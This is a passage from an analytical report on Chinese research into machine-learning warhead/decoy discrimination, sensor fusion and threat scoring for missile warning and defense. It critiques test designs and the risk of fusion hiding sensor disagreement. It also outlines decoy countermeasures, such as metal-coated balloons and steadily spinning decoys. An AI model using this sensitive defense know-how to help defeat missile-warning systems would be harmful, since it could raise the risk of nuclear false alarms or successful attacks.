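The same team examined which parts of an image influenced several networks' decisions. The target's immediate surroundings mattered most, but cloud edges, building outlines and vegetation elsewhere in the image also mattered. Much of a network's advantage over a fixed filter probably comes from using this context. For the same reason, a network trained over one kind of terrain, season or cloud may do worse over another, even if the target looks the same.

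### Too few launches to test on

The benchmarks are small. The detection rates in the 2026 paper are consistent with test sets of 262 and 297 targets, so one percentage point is about three targets. Bouwmans and colleagues complain that the field has no single large, realistic set of images. They add that the usual scores don't account for how hard the images were, which makes a score of 97 percent hard to interpret.

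Showing that a missile detector rarely misses a launch requires data from many launches. A detector that caught all 403 missiles in a year like 2014 could still miss as many as one in 135, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Showing that it misses fewer than one in a thousand would take about 3,000 launches without a miss. China has had infrared warning satellites for only a few years and has probably recorded far fewer launches than the United States. None of the launches in either country's records was a nuclear attack. Developers can add simulated plumes to real backgrounds, but a network may then learn to recognize the simulation.

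False alarms are much easier to study than real launches, because fires, clouds and reflections supply new examples every day. Developers can therefore measure fairly well how many false alarms a new classifier removes, but have only a vague idea of how many real launches it would dismiss. Even the data on false alarms lack some important cases. The Soviet satellite system had only just entered service when it gave a false alarm in 1983, and months of ordinary cloud images might not have included the alignment of sun, cloud and missile base that caused it.

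## Telling warheads from decoys with deep learning

A long-range missile releases one or more warheads, and sometimes decoys, soon after its engines burn out. Its spent upper stage and scraps from the separation coast along with them. Space has almost no air to slow light objects more than heavy ones, so a decoy balloon follows the same path as a warhead. According to *An Overview of Sensors for Long Range Missile Defense*, current sensors cannot tell the two apart by trajectory or by shape. Infrared sensors can compare their heat, but an attacker can warm or cool the balloon.

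*Research progress on radar target recognition of ballistic missile* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reviews two decades of attempts to tell warheads from decoys with radar. The first author, Li Kaiming, is an associate professor who specializes in radar imaging and target recognition. The review, in the Chinese journal *Systems Engineering and Electronics*, calls the classification of missile targets a core problem of missile defense. It describes the main countries' defense systems, then older classification methods, then deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers. The works it cites on defense systems mostly concern the United States, Russia, India and Israel, and none of their titles mentions China's own system.

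The review cites more than 160 works, about 30 of them on neural networks. Nine of these appear to share one co-author, Feng Cunqian. Zhang Yuanpeng, the review's second author, is first author of another four. Two groups may therefore account for around two-fifths of the neural-network papers. The list also includes six theses from the PLA's National University of Defense Technology, dated 2009 to 2019, so the PLA has been training students on this problem since at least 2009.

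### What a radar can measure

The simplest measurement is how strongly an object reflects the radar's pulses. This depends on the object's angle to the radar, so the reflected strength rises and falls as the object wobbles. Even a radar that can only detect the object as a single point can record this.

A radar that transmits over a wide band of frequencies can also divide the object into slices along the line of sight. Each slice is as thick as the speed of light divided by twice the bandwidth, or 15 centimeters for one gigahertz. The result is a range profile, a row of peaks that might come from the tip of a cone, a joint and the base. The profile shows the object's rough length and the number of strongly reflecting points, though the apparent length changes as the object turns.

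The third measurement uses the Doppler effect. A part moving toward the radar at speed v shifts the frequency of the echo by 2v/λ, where λ is the radar's wavelength. Suppose the tip of a warhead is one meter from its center of mass, and the warhead's axis tilts 5 degrees and sweeps around twice a second. The tip then moves in a circle at about 1.1 meters per second. At 10 gigahertz, where the wavelength is 3 centimeters, this motion shifts the echo's frequency up and down by up to 73 hertz, an effect called micro-Doppler. The warhead's flight toward the radar at, say, 7 kilometers per second causes a shift of about 467,000 hertz, which software has to estimate and remove first.

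*Classification of Space Objects by Using Deep Learning with Micro-Doppler Signature Images* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2021) recommends frequencies of 8 to 12 gigahertz for detecting movements of a few centimeters. Most of the simulated radars in the experiments below work at about 10 gigahertz. Large warning radars often use much lower frequencies. American ones work at around 0.45 gigahertz, where the same wobble would cause a shift of only about 3 hertz. Such a radar may therefore be poor at telling warheads from decoys, even if it is very good at detecting the cloud that contains them.

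Motion helps distinguish warheads from debris because designers make a warhead spin to keep it pointing the right way for reentry. A disturbance at separation makes it wobble like a top, usually at a small angle. Debris tumbles because it has nothing to steady it.

Researchers disagree about how decoys move. Jung and colleagues, who are South Korean, say that decoys tumble like debris. Wei, Zhang and Zhang assume that decoys spin and wobble like warheads, but more widely, in *A Weighted Decision-Level Fusion Architecture for Ballistic Target Classification in Midcourse Phase* (2022). In their Nanjing University simulation, warheads tilt by 5 or 8 degrees, heavy decoys by 10 or 12, and light decoys by 15 or 20. The simulated warheads and decoys come in the same two shapes, so the difference between a warhead and a heavy decoy can be as small as two degrees of tilt.

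The choice strongly affects the results. With one of Wei and colleagues' wideband radars, a simple classifier scored 100 percent on debris and 72 percent on warheads, on a measure that counts both missed objects and false identifications. Tumbling debris is easy to recognize, so a classifier that only has to separate it from cones has an easier job. An attacker who knows this has a reason to build decoys that spin steadily.

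### From chosen features to learned ones

In older methods, an engineer decided in advance which properties of the echo mattered. *A Statistical Identification Method of Polarimetric High Resolution Rangeprofile* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, National University of Defense Technology, 2006) reduced each range profile to numbers describing how many slices reflected strongly and how strongly, then used a statistical classifier to choose the most probable class. *Research on the Discrimination of the Ballistic targets Based on MicroDoppler analysis* (Liu, Li and Du, 2010) modeled the motion of a missile and a decoy, simulated their echoes and extracted the frequency shifts. A defense research fund helped pay for the 2010 work.

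Wei and colleagues also chose their features by hand. For radars that show an object only as a point, they used the echo's average strength, spread, rhythm and similar statistics. For wideband radars, they used the object's length, number of reflecting points and wobble rate. They fed these features into nine conventional classifiers and averaged the results.

Of the three simulated radars with the same frequency and bandwidth, the one that took one reading a second averaged 76 percent accuracy after ten seconds, while the one that took 500 a second averaged 85 percent after two. The radars were in different places, which may explain part of the gap, but taking too few readings a second should also lower accuracy. A radar needs more than three readings a second to capture the motion of an object that wobbles 1.5 times a second. A warning radar that has to divide its time among many objects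 may not be able to take that many readings of each.

Combining all five radars raised accuracy further. But even the best hand-chosen features leave out whatever the engineer did not think of. A neural network can learn its own features. Its usual input is a spectrogram, a plot of frequency over time in which a wobbling object appears as a wavy line, and an engineer doesn't have to specify that the height or spacing of the waves matters.

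Jung and colleagues used two copies of ResNet-18, an 18-layer network already trained on another, much larger collection of images. One copy took spectrograms, and the other took images showing how often each frequency shift recurs. The six classes of object were three cones (plain, rounded and finned) and three pieces of debris (a cylinder, a curved plate and a flat plate). The noise ranged from a hundredth of the signal's power to ten times it.

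The pair of networks classified 97.26 percent of objects correctly after one second of observation, 98.22 percent after two and 98.79 percent after four. The slowest objects make only a quarter of a turn in one second, which helps explain why accuracy rose with longer observation. Adding the second picture raised accuracy by at most 0.39 percentage points over ResNet-18 with the spectrogram alone.

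These totals pool all the noise levels, so they do not show how quickly accuracy falls as noise rises. They also do not show how many warheads the network misclassified. Only 28 percent of the images show cones, so if every error at one second had fallen on a cone, the network would have misclassified about one cone in ten. That is unlikely, but the overall accuracy does not rule it out. The experiment also had no decoys designed to resemble a warhead.

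Yang, Wei and Zhang (2024), in *Midcourse Ballistic Target Recognition Based on ResNet18-SVM*, included heavy and light decoys along with warheads and debris. They were concerned that deep learning alone performs poorly when there are few examples to learn from, so they used ResNet-18 to extract the features and a support vector machine, an older method that finds the widest gap between classes, to classify the targets. This raised the recognition rate by 1.9 percent on average. Across different noise levels, the combined model's average precision was also 4.46 to 16.3 percent higher than that of three other networks, which suggests that networks that all do well on clean data may differ considerably in noise.

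Newer work keeps changing the network. *基于改进鲸鱼算法和BiGRU的弹道目标HRRP识别方法* (2025), roughly "A method for recognizing ballistic targets from range profiles using an improved whale algorithm and BiGRU", describes a network that processes a series of range profiles both forward and backward in time. The "whale algorithm" is a search procedure that sets the network's parameters. A better network still needs good data, and another Chinese survey, *Review of radar target recognition based on HRRP*, treats recognition from small samples as one of its two main problems. It also says that radar target recognition is important for strategic early warning, which many papers on warheads and decoys don't mention.

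### The simulator as teacher

The experiments by Wei, Jung and Yang and their colleagues all used simulated echoes, produced in much the same way. An engineer draws the object on a computer, and electromagnetic software calculates how strongly it would reflect radar waves from each angle. Equations describe how the object wobbles or tumbles. At each instant the program works out the viewing angle, looks up the reflection for that angle and adds random noise.

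Jung and colleagues explain that it is hard to collect radar measurements of real cones and debris making these movements. Of the studies above, only the oldest, by Feng and colleagues, reports a test on measured data, and it did not use a neural network. Its abstract refers to measured "missile-type targets", which could mean either models in a test chamber or missiles in flight.

A test on simulated data can overstate a network's performance even when the simulation models reflections accurately. Jung and colleagues varied each object's rotation rate, tilt and viewing angle in fixed steps. The number of images they report matches eight versions of every simulated scene, seven with different amounts of noise and one with none. They then divided the images at random, using 80 percent for training and 10 percent for testing. Almost every test image would therefore have had another version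 of the same scene in the training set, so the network was mostly classifying scenes it had already learned.

Wei and colleagues had a similar problem. They cut one 280-second recording of each object into overlapping windows, starting a new one every second, and randomly assigned four-fifths of the windows to training. With ten-second windows, neighbors share nine seconds of data, and a typical test window had a 96 percent chance that at least one of its immediate neighbors was in the training set. All the recordings came from a single missile trajectory, and they acknowledge that the method needs testing on more trajectories and radar positions.

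A fairer test would hold back whole flights, or whole kinds of missile. *Generalized Zero-Shot Space Target Recognition Based on Global-Local Visual Feature Embedding Network* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2023) came closer to this. Three of its six authors, including Li Kaiming, also wrote the 2025 review, and the paper's affiliations include the Air Force Early Warning Academy and the Air Force Engineering University. The team simulated nine classes from three shapes and four kinds of motion (the cylinder only tumbles). Each simulated radar observation lasted two seconds, with a signal about three times as strong as the noise. The team then left some classes out of training and gave the network only nine yes-or-no attributes describing each one.

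| Classes left out of training | Accuracy on familiar classes | Accuracy on left-out classes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 of 9 | 99.6% | 97.1% |
| 2 of 9 | 98.1% | 86.1% |
| 3 of 9 | 80.8% | 64.1% |

These figures are for the harder of two ways of choosing the left-out classes. Even then, the network had already seen the shape and motion of each left-out object in other combinations. An unfamiliar missile could have a new shape, coating and motion all at once, and nobody would supply a list of its attributes.

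Part of the result also depends on a penalty that Zhang and colleagues subtracted from the scores of the familiar classes, because a network trained only on those classes tends to assign everything to one of them. They set the penalty using a validation set that included examples of the left-out classes. In the easier version of the test, with two classes left out, accuracy on those classes was 89.7 percent with the penalty and 54.1 percent without it. A military unit facing a new foreign missile would have no examples of it to set the penalty with. I think the lower figure is therefore the better guide to real performance, but it also comes from a simulation and may be optimistic.

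China can collect better data than these papers use by recording its own missile tests at ranges such as Korla. But Chinese warheads and decoys are only a partial substitute for American ones, and the United States has little reason to fly its best decoys where Chinese radars can study them.

The attacker can also adapt. Xu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Review on Intelligent Radar Target Recognition Methods*, say traditional recognition methods have become less effective partly because of false targets and improved camouflage. Neural networks may cope better with the tricks in their training data, but an attacker will look for others. One is to put the warhead inside a metal-coated balloon. The radar would then measure the balloon's surface, and the warhead would contribute little or nothing to the echo.

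New tricks also make errors come in groups. Suppose a cloud contains one warhead and 30 decoys, and a classifier is right about each object 97 percent of the time. On average it would mistake about one decoy for a warhead, which a defender could tolerate. But if the decoys are identical, a classifier that mistakes one for a warhead may well mistake most of them, and its average accuracy on other decoys would not reveal this.

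### Which object to hit, and whether this is an attack

In missile defense, mistaking a decoy for a warhead can use up an interceptor, and mistaking a warhead for a decoy lets it through. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Space Target Classification Improvement by Generating Micro-Doppler Signatures Considering Incident Angle*, give interception as the reason for separating targets from debris and decoys in midcourse. Most of the literature in Li Kaiming's review makes sense as missile-defense research, whether or not anyone in nuclear warning uses it.

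Sorting warheads from decoys improves the estimate of how many warheads are coming, which is part of attack assessment. But it does little to show whether the attack is real, which a leader needs to know before deciding whether to launch a nuclear counterstrike. One warhead among 30 decoys is still a missile attack, and the trajectory of the whole cloud already gives a good idea of where it came from and where it will land. Sorting also can't show whether a warhead is nuclear, since radar measures the outside of an object and a conventional warhead can have the same shape and wobble.

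Coarser distinctions would be more useful for that decision, such as telling a missile from a space launch or a regional missile from an intercontinental one. Lee and colleagues describe estimating a missile's total length from range profiles while its engines are still burning, though a radar may get only 10 to 20 measurements in that time. *Ballistic missile target recognition technology based on track residuals* (Sun, Qin and colleagues, 2026) recognizes targets using the differences between their measured and predicted tracks. This might suit a warning radar better, because it uses tracking data the radar already produces.

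Classifiers built for missile defense also assume that every object belongs to one of their known classes, which a warning system cannot assume. A program that sorts objects into warheads, heavy decoys, light decoys and debris will put anything it receives, including a dead satellite, into one of those four classes. A warning system would need to identify objects that fit none of them, and the experiment by Zhang and colleagues suggests that these networks are weakest at recognizing unfamiliar objects.

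Telling warheads from decoys also takes time. The computing is quick and the observation may last only a few seconds, but the objects must first separate and come within range of a suitable radar. In the simulation by Wei and colleagues, the radars observe the cloud of objects from 9 minutes after launch until nearly 14 minutes after. Waiting that long would make sense only if the result could change a leader's decision. A report that most of the objects are decoys should not reassure anyone, because attackers usually send decoys to protect real warheads.

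## Fusing several sensors into one verdict

A warning center may have a satellite's heat readings, one radar's track and another radar's range profile for the same object, and these can conflict. Chinese engineers have worked on this problem for more than a decade. In *Target Identification Method for BM Based on DSmT* (2013), Jin, Lan and colleagues called identifying missiles from several sensors a persistent difficulty in missile defense. They proposed a way to combine ambiguous and inconsistent reports and tested it in simulation.

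Software can combine data from several sensors early or late in processing. In *Multi-level Adaptive Cooperative Processing Technique for Multi-radar*, Liu, Lü and colleagues (2024) describe four levels at which a group of radars can combine data: raw signals, features, plots (single detections) and tracks. Combining raw signals lets weak echoes add up, but the radars must send a lot of data, so the team also designed a feature-level method that sends less. Combining tracks needs the least data, but by then each radar has discarded whatever fell below its own threshold. Software that merges tracks starts with a separate result from each radar, while software that merges raw signals produces only one result for the whole group.

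### When one sensor disagrees

The arithmetic of fusion is easiest to follow in Li Changxi, Zhou Yan and Lin Han's *A new method of ballistic mission target recognition* (2015) ("mission" is a slip for "missile"). Li and Zhou were at the Air Force Early Warning Academy, and Lin was at a civilian college in Fujian. In their examples, five sensors observe one object, and each divides 100 percent of belief among "warhead", "decoy" and "other".

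The method starts from Dempster–Shafer theory, a mathematical way of combining uncertain evidence. The theory allows a sensor to put some belief on "warhead or decoy" without choosing between them. None of the examples uses that option, so the rule reduces to multiplication:

fused belief in "warhead" = (w₁ × w₂ × w₃ × w₄ × w₅) / K

Here w₁ to w₅ are the belief values for "warhead" from the five sensors. K is the sum of the same product for all three possibilities, and dividing by it makes the results add up to 100 percent.

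Combining sensor readings by multiplication turns several weak indications into a strong one. In one example, four sensors put "warhead" at 50 to 55 percent, a fifth puts it at 90 percent, and the fused figure is 98.4 percent. That is reasonable if the sensors' errors are independent, but if one sensor repeats another's mistake, the rule counts the same evidence twice.

The rule also breaks down when a sensor gives a possibility no chance at all. In this example one of the five sensors is nearly sure that the object is a decoy:

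| Source | Warhead | Decoy | Other |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Air surveillance radar | 50% | 20% | 30% |
| Friend-or-foe interrogator | 0% | 90% | 10% |
| Airborne early warning radar | 55% | 10% | 35% |
| Receiver for radio emissions | 55% | 10% | 35% |
| Photoelectric sensor | 50% | 20% | 30% |
| Fused by the ordinary rule | 0% | 24.6% | 75.4% |
| Fused by Li, Zhou and Lin's method | 97.1% | 0.1% | 2.8% |

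Because one sensor assigns zero belief to a warhead, the ordinary rule reduces the combined belief in a warhead to zero, despite support from the other four sensors. The rule then selects "other", even though no sensor gave it the highest value.

Li, Zhou and Lin avoid this by separating the sensor whose reading conflicts with the rest. The other four give 86.9 percent for "warhead". A knowledge base, which draws on information such as intelligence and sensor performance, then replaces the fifth sensor's reading with its own estimate of 75 percent warhead, 10 percent decoy and 15 percent other. Multiplying the two sets of figures gives 97.1 percent for "warhead".

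As a result, a conflicting reading from one sensor makes the system more confident that the object is a warhead. If the fifth sensor had mildly agreed with the others, at 50, 20 and 30 percent, the ordinary rule would have given 91.8 percent. The knowledge base also produces the same 75, 10 and 15 percent in all three examples that contain a serious conflict, including one in which two sensors each assign 100 percent to opposite answers. The figures therefore look like assumptions, not estimates that change with the evidence. Li, Zhou and Lin acknowledge that they have not settled how to determine this trust, or how robust and fast the system would be.

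The choice of sensors is odd too. A friend-or-foe interrogator sends a coded signal to an aircraft and receives a coded reply, so it is hard to see how it could produce a 90 percent probability that an object in space is a decoy. The sensors listed come from air and missile defense, and none is a warning satellite.

The reasoning makes more sense for missile defense. Li, Zhou and Lin assume that in a mature system most sensors agree and that conflicts come from enemy disguises or jamming, so a sensor that disagrees with the rest has probably been fooled. A missile-defense crew that wrongly overrules a sensor may waste an interceptor. *Integrated Target Discrimination Model in Missile Defense System*, another Chinese proposal, similarly weights each source by its reliability and its agreement with the others to suppress outliers. In nuclear warning, though, the outlier may be the only correct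 result. If the same error affected four radars, they would have a majority over the one infrared sensor that was right.

### Looking again until the answer is firm

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *TemporalSpatial Sequential Fusion Recognition Method of Ballistic Missile Target*, replaced the knowledge base with a fuzzy neural network. They wanted to fix earlier methods' inefficiency and poor performance in noise. The group again included Lin Han, and Li Changxi now also listed PLA Unit 66132 in Beijing as an affiliation.

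In a fuzzy system, a measurement can partly belong to a category. A wobble of 8 degrees might count as 0.7 "small" and 0.3 "large". Rules combine these degrees of membership, for example "if the wobble is small and the object is heavy, it is a warhead". In a fuzzy neural network, the program learns the category boundaries and the weight of each rule from examples. The 2017 model takes several features from several sensors as inputs and has several outputs, which would normally be scores, one for each type of object.

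The number of rules can grow quickly. With three sensors, three features per sensor and three grades per feature, a rule for every combination would mean 3⁹, or 19,683 rules. Li and Zhou's group fuses in layers, which can reduce that number. If the first layer handles each sensor separately, it needs 27 rules per sensor, and combining the three results takes another 27, for a total of 108. This division would also give a separate result for each sensor before the results are combined.

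The second half of the method combines results over time. The program fuses the sensors' data at one moment, does the same at the next moment, and fuses the two results. If the combined result falls short of a recognition threshold, the program adds another moment. Once the result meets the threshold, the program stops and gives its decision.

Suppose the threshold is 95 percent and each look gives 70 percent warhead, 20 percent decoy and 10 percent other. If the program combined looks by multiplication, as in the 2015 paper, the belief in "warhead" would be 70 percent after one look, 90.7 percent after two and 97.4 percent after three, when the program would stop. This would use radar time efficiently, because clear cases would need fewer looks than difficult ones. But a decoy that gave the same 70 percent warhead reading every time would also pass on the third look, just as a lasting glint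 off cloud can pass a test that requires several detections in a row.

Li and Zhou's group report in their abstract that an experiment confirmed the model's effectiveness and resistance to noise, but they give no accuracy figure. In 2018 Lin Han, Li Changxi and Chen Lijuan published another article in *Modern Defense Technology* on recognizing missiles with the same kind of network. Richter and Tom say both articles use AI-assisted models to combine a missile's characteristics from several sensors into a fused output, but they report no test results for either. The articles use the same model and share two authors, so they probably came from one project.

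### From Korla to Nanjing

The third fusion proposal is the paper that Richter and Tom traced to the Korla test complex. Xue Guibin, Feng Shuxing, Ni Xu and Zhang Jingdong, of PLA units 63618 and 63615, published this design for a missile recognition system in 2021. Richter and Tom say it aims to make detection faster and more automated by fusing data from multiple sensors. The article is only three pages long, which leaves little space to report trials, and Richter and Tom mention no test. A missile range also has to identify the objects in its own test flights, so the design may not have been meant for the national warning network.

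According to the defense news site Army Recognition, the *South China Morning Post* reported on September 30, 2025, that China had built a prototype of a much larger system, a global missile-defense platform, before the United States had settled the design of its planned Golden Dome. The Star reprinted the report as *China deploys prototype of missile defence system with planet-wide coverage* (2025). A team under Li Xudong at the Nanjing Research Institute of Electronics Technology, a large state radar developer, built what it calls a "distributed early warning detection big data platform". The report says that the PLA has deployed the prototype and that it can monitor a thousand missiles at once.

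The team described the platform in the journal *Modern Radar*, on September 2 according to the report, though Asia Times dates the paper to July. The passages quoted from the paper do not support the claim about a thousand missiles. They describe a prototype that can handle "up to 1,000 data processing tasks" across its nodes, and one missile could require several tasks. If five sensors each had to track, image and identify every missile, 1,000 tasks would cover about 67 missiles. The larger claim still spread, and Army Recognition's headline was about tracking up to 1,000 American missiles.

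"Planet-wide coverage" is also doubtful. Coverage depends on the sensors that feed the platform, and China has perhaps five warning satellites and a handful of large radars.

The paper's claims are more modest. The platform collects tracks, detection images, launch alerts, warnings of incoming threats and identification results from the top-level nodes of existing warning systems, and makes them available in one place. Li Xudong's team says it has tested the prototype on several of these systems. The prototype works without an overhaul of the older equipment and uses QUIC, an internet protocol that copes well with congested or interrupted connections.

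This is mostly a way of moving and organizing data. The Star reports that the researchers want to use the collected data to train AI later. Such data could be very valuable because the papers on warheads and decoys rely on simulated echoes, and Li, Zhou and Lin made up their sensor readings. Records of real launches, each observed by several sensors, would show how often the sensors disagree and which one was right.

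A platform that gathers finished results could keep each sensor's conclusion separate, showing a satellite's launch alert beside a radar track with their sources attached. It could just as easily feed both into a program that returns a single score. It is unclear from the quoted passages whether officers at headquarters would see the separate conclusions or the combined score.

### Why the second sensor has to be independent

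The argument for keeping those conclusions separate is that two independent sensors rarely make the same mistake at the same time. U.S. Strategic Command uses dual phenomenology to set the threat level when a satellite detects a possible missile, according to the Nautilus Institute, a security research group. The command's instruction also describes stereo coverage, in which two satellites view the same plume from different angles, as valuable. Stereo coverage helps locate the plume and can reveal a faulty detector, but both satellites detect heat, so the same hot object could cause a false detection on both.

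Suppose that a satellite system and a radar system each raise a false alarm on one day in 1,000. If their errors are independent, both do so on the same day with probability

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000

or once in about 2,700 years. Now suppose that a tenth of the satellite system's false alarms have a cause that also sets off the radars. The probability becomes roughly

1/1,000 × 1/10 = 1/10,000

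or once in about 27 years. A modest overlap in causes makes a joint false alarm a hundred times as likely.

The difference is even larger if the two alarms have to come close together. Independent alarms on the same day might be ten hours apart, and no one would take them for the same attack. Independent errors fall within the same ten-minute period only once in about 390,000 years. A shared cause would usually set off both systems at nearly the same time, so the rate of false alarms from shared causes stays at once in 27 years. Nearly all the remaining danger then comes from shared causes, and making each sensor less noisy does little to reduce it.

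Software, as well as natural events, can cause false agreement between sensors. Exercise data fed into a common computer, as in 1979, can look like confirmation from every sensor at once. Two classifiers trained on the same simulated missile may make the same mistakes. Automatic cueing can also cause false agreement. If a satellite alert prompts a radar to search one patch of sky with a lower threshold, the radar is more likely to make a false detection there. If the chance of one rises to one in 100, the two systems falsely agree on one day in 100,000, ten times as often as independent sensors would.

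Radars may increasingly cue one another. *A survey on autonomous coordination technology for radar networks* (Hu, Ding and colleagues, 2026), whose lead authors are at the Air Force Early Warning Academy, covers research on radars that coordinate their own sensing and decisions. Such networks should find more targets, but agreement between the radars becomes weaker evidence as they direct one another more.

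Even two fully independent sensors confirm only that an object exists. Both would correctly detect a research rocket, which produces a real plume and a real track, but someone would still have to work out that it is not a weapon.

### What a fused verdict can hide

Richter and Tom argue that people in the command center must know which sensor each piece of evidence came from to apply dual phenomenology, and that a fused verdict can make this hard to trace. With a nuclear strike possibly minutes away, operators may prefer one confident answer to waiting for two separate systems to agree. Richter and Tom add that some Chinese experts expect AI and fusion to reduce false alarms without slowing the response, which would make a strict two-sensor rule seem less necessary.

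Multiplication can hide a disagreement between sensors. In an invented example, the satellite software gives a 99.9 percent likelihood of an attack, while the radar software gives only 10 percent. Multiplying gives 99.9 × 10 for an attack and 0.1 × 90 against, or 999 to 9, so the fused verdict is 99.1 percent. An officer who saw only that figure would not know that the radar evidence was nine to one against an attack. A rule that each sensor must reach 90 percent on its own would have prevented confirmation.

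The fused figure of 99.1 percent also does not mean that an attack is 99.1 percent likely, because multiplication treats attack and no attack as equally likely at the start. In peacetime, an attack at any given moment is extremely unlikely. If the chance was one in a million before the alarm, the two conflicting readings raise it only to about one in 9,000. With the same starting chance, two readings of 99.9 percent would raise it to about even if the sensors' errors were independent. In a crisis where the chance of attack was already one in 1,000, the conflicting readings would raise it to 10 percent. The same fused figure can therefore call for very different responses, depending on the political situation.

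Still, the mathematics does not require a system to discard the separate verdicts. The 2015 method starts with a separate judgment from each sensor, and a display could show all five beside the result. Richter and Tom partly concede the point, writing that fusion "does not necessarily mean" that China has no such rule. The American network automatically passes targets from one sensor to the next, yet Strategic Command applies dual phenomenology.

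The separation is harder to recover when a single neural network takes in features from different sensors, because there may be no separate satellite verdict to display. But much of the Chinese work combines radars with other radars. For example, *Distributed Radar True and False Target Identification Method* (Di, Cen and colleagues, 2025) uses one neural network to combine different characteristics of the echoes in a distributed radar system. All the radars in such a system rely on reflected radio waves, so together they count as one kind of evidence. Combining them does not weaken dual phenomenology as long as the infrared evidence stays separate.

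Richter and Tom acknowledge that fusion also has advantages. It reduces the effect of noise or errors in any one sensor, and the system can keep working if a sensor fails. A rule that requires both sensors has the opposite weakness. The table extends the earlier example by assuming that each system independently catches 95 percent of real attacks.

| Rule for raising the alarm | False alarms | Real attacks missed |
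| --- | --- | --- |
| Either system is enough | About one in 500 days | 1 in 400 |
| Both systems, independent errors | About one in 2,700 years | About 1 in 10 |
| Both systems, with a tenth of one system's false alarms shared | About one in 27 years | About 1 in 10 |

An attacker could make the last column much worse. If China strictly required both kinds of sensor to confirm an attack, disabling its few warning satellites would prevent confirmation, even if the radars clearly detected the missiles. A country that worries about missing an attack therefore has good reason to want some flexibility. One compromise would be to raise the alert level and disperse mobile launchers on a warning from one kind of sensor, but require both before any launch. If one kind were lost, leaders could still decide to rely on the other, but they would do so knowingly.

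Dual phenomenology is also hard to apply to cruise missiles and bombers. Richter and Tom note that these have much weaker infrared signatures than ballistic missiles, so a satellite may not be able to confirm what a radar detects. They cite a Chinese analyst who wrote in 2024 that people cannot keep up with the growing number of satellite images needed to track stealth aircraft. Even a confirmed track would not show what a cruise missile is armed with, since many can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead.

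### Signs that China keeps separate checks

Richter and Tom say it is difficult to judge with high confidence whether China requires two independent confirmations. They list three things that would suggest it does:

- evidence that fused results only advise or support, and are not the basis for nuclear use
- "dual algorithms", or separate assessments for each type of sensor
- more discussion among leaders, or in politics generally, of the danger of false alarms in strategic warning

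They find few of these signs in Chinese journals and discussions and conclude that China is probably not pursuing a robust version of the rule as a strategic priority. The engineering papers only weakly support that conclusion. Two of the three fusion proposals they cite probably come from one project, and the 2015 paper by the same group was about missile defense. Engineers who write about identifying a warhead have little reason to discuss what should happen before a nuclear launch, and a government might well keep such a rule secret.

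The absence of public debate among leaders may be stronger evidence, though secrecy affects that too. Richter and Tom cite Zhou Bo, a retired PLA senior colonel, who argued in 2024 that false alarms will become more likely if the major powers all raise the readiness of their nuclear forces. But Zhou no longer holds a command, and his argument was about readiness, not how many sensors should have to agree.

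The sign most likely to appear in technical writing is a separate assessment for each type of sensor. The Nanjing platform comes close, because it collects launch alerts and tracking data as distinct products. A design would be better evidence if its infrared and radar assessments used different software and training data, and if the people who report to the leadership could still see when the two disagreed.

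## Scoring threats and predicting where a missile will land

A commander who knows that an incoming object is a warhead still needs to know how dangerous it is and where it will land. The large Chinese literature on threat assessment deals with how dangerous a target is. *Progress in military target threat assessment research* (Song, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a review from the National University of Defense Technology, bases the assessment on the target's capability, its intent and the battlefield situation. The review appeared in print in July 2026.

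The review lists 42 indicators that other researchers have used. They cover the target's physical abilities (such as stealth and firepower), its links to other enemy units, its intent, the value of what it threatens, and the terrain and weather. Sensors and intelligence can supply many of these, but nobody can measure intent directly, so engineers infer it from movement. Eight of the eleven indicators that Song and colleagues classify as intent describe position or motion, such as height, heading and time to arrival. This inference is reasonable in an air battle, where a bomber flying straight at an airbase probably means to attack it.

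The review also sets out seven families of methods and their weaknesses.

| Method | How it produces a score | Weakness the review admits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Multi-attribute decision analysis | Weights the indicators and combines them | Highly subjective |
| Fuzzy theory | Lets a value belong partly to several grades | Complicated |
| Bayesian networks | Update linked probabilities as evidence arrives | Depend on data; heavy computation |
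| Neural networks | Learn from examples that already have scores | A black box, hard to explain |
| Cloud models | Turn verbal grades into spreads of numbers | Complicated; need expert knowledge |
| Extreme learning machines | Train only the last layer of a simple network | Limited on complex problems |
| Dempster–Shafer theory | Combines degrees of belief from several sources | Highly subjective |

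### Turning an aircraft into a number

*A Review of Research on Multiple Attribute Decision-Making Methods in Target Threat* divides the work into four steps: choosing indicators, describing each one, setting weights and ranking the targets. In the simplest version, the software converts each indicator to a number between 0 and 1 and adds them up:

threat score = w₁μ₁ + w₂μ₂ + … + wₙμₙ

Each μ is an indicator and each w is its weight. The weights add up to 1.

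Chen, Liu and Liang (2019), in *基于GA-SLFRWNN的空中目标威胁评估* (roughly, "Threat assessment of air targets with a GA-SLFRWNN network"), print twelve rows from a table of air targets. The table below shows four of them. The published scores come from the paper, and the equal-weight scores apply its conversion rules and weight the six indicators equally.

| Target | Speed (m/s) | Heading | Jamming | Height | Distance (km) | Equal-weight score | Published score |
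| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small aircraft A | 750 | 150° | Medium | Very low | 400 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| Small aircraft B | 650 | 80° | Strong | Medium | 200 | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| Large aircraft | 650 | 110° | Strong | Low | 280 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Helicopter | 80 | 20° | Weak | Low | 210 | 0.47 | 0.36 |

For small aircraft B, the rules give 0.3 for its type, 0.7 for strong jamming, 0.7 for its heading and 0.4 for medium height. Distance depends on the other targets:

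μ = (largest distance − own distance) / (largest distance − smallest distance)

The twelve targets are between 160 and 400 kilometers away, so a target at 200 kilometers scores 0.83. The same calculation for speed gives 0.85, after correcting what looks like a misprint in the paper's formula. The six scores average 0.63.

The conversion rules produce some odd scores. A heading of 10 degrees scores 0.9 and one of 350 degrees scores 0, though the two courses are only 20 degrees apart. An ordinary missile gets 0.1 for its type and a helicopter gets 0.2. In a weighted sum, these scores would make the missile the smaller threat, although a neural network could learn to treat the number as a label.

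The choice of weights can change the ranking substantially. *Target threat assessment model based on operational situation and improved CRITIC-TOPSIS* (Su, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) lists values for height, distance, speed, arrival time, size and intent. With equal weights, target 37 ranks third among six of its targets and target 30 ranks fifth. If intent counts for half the score and the other indicators share the rest, target 30 rises to second and target 37 drops to last. The intent values are round numbers between 0.3 and 0.7, so they look like assigned grades rather than measurements.

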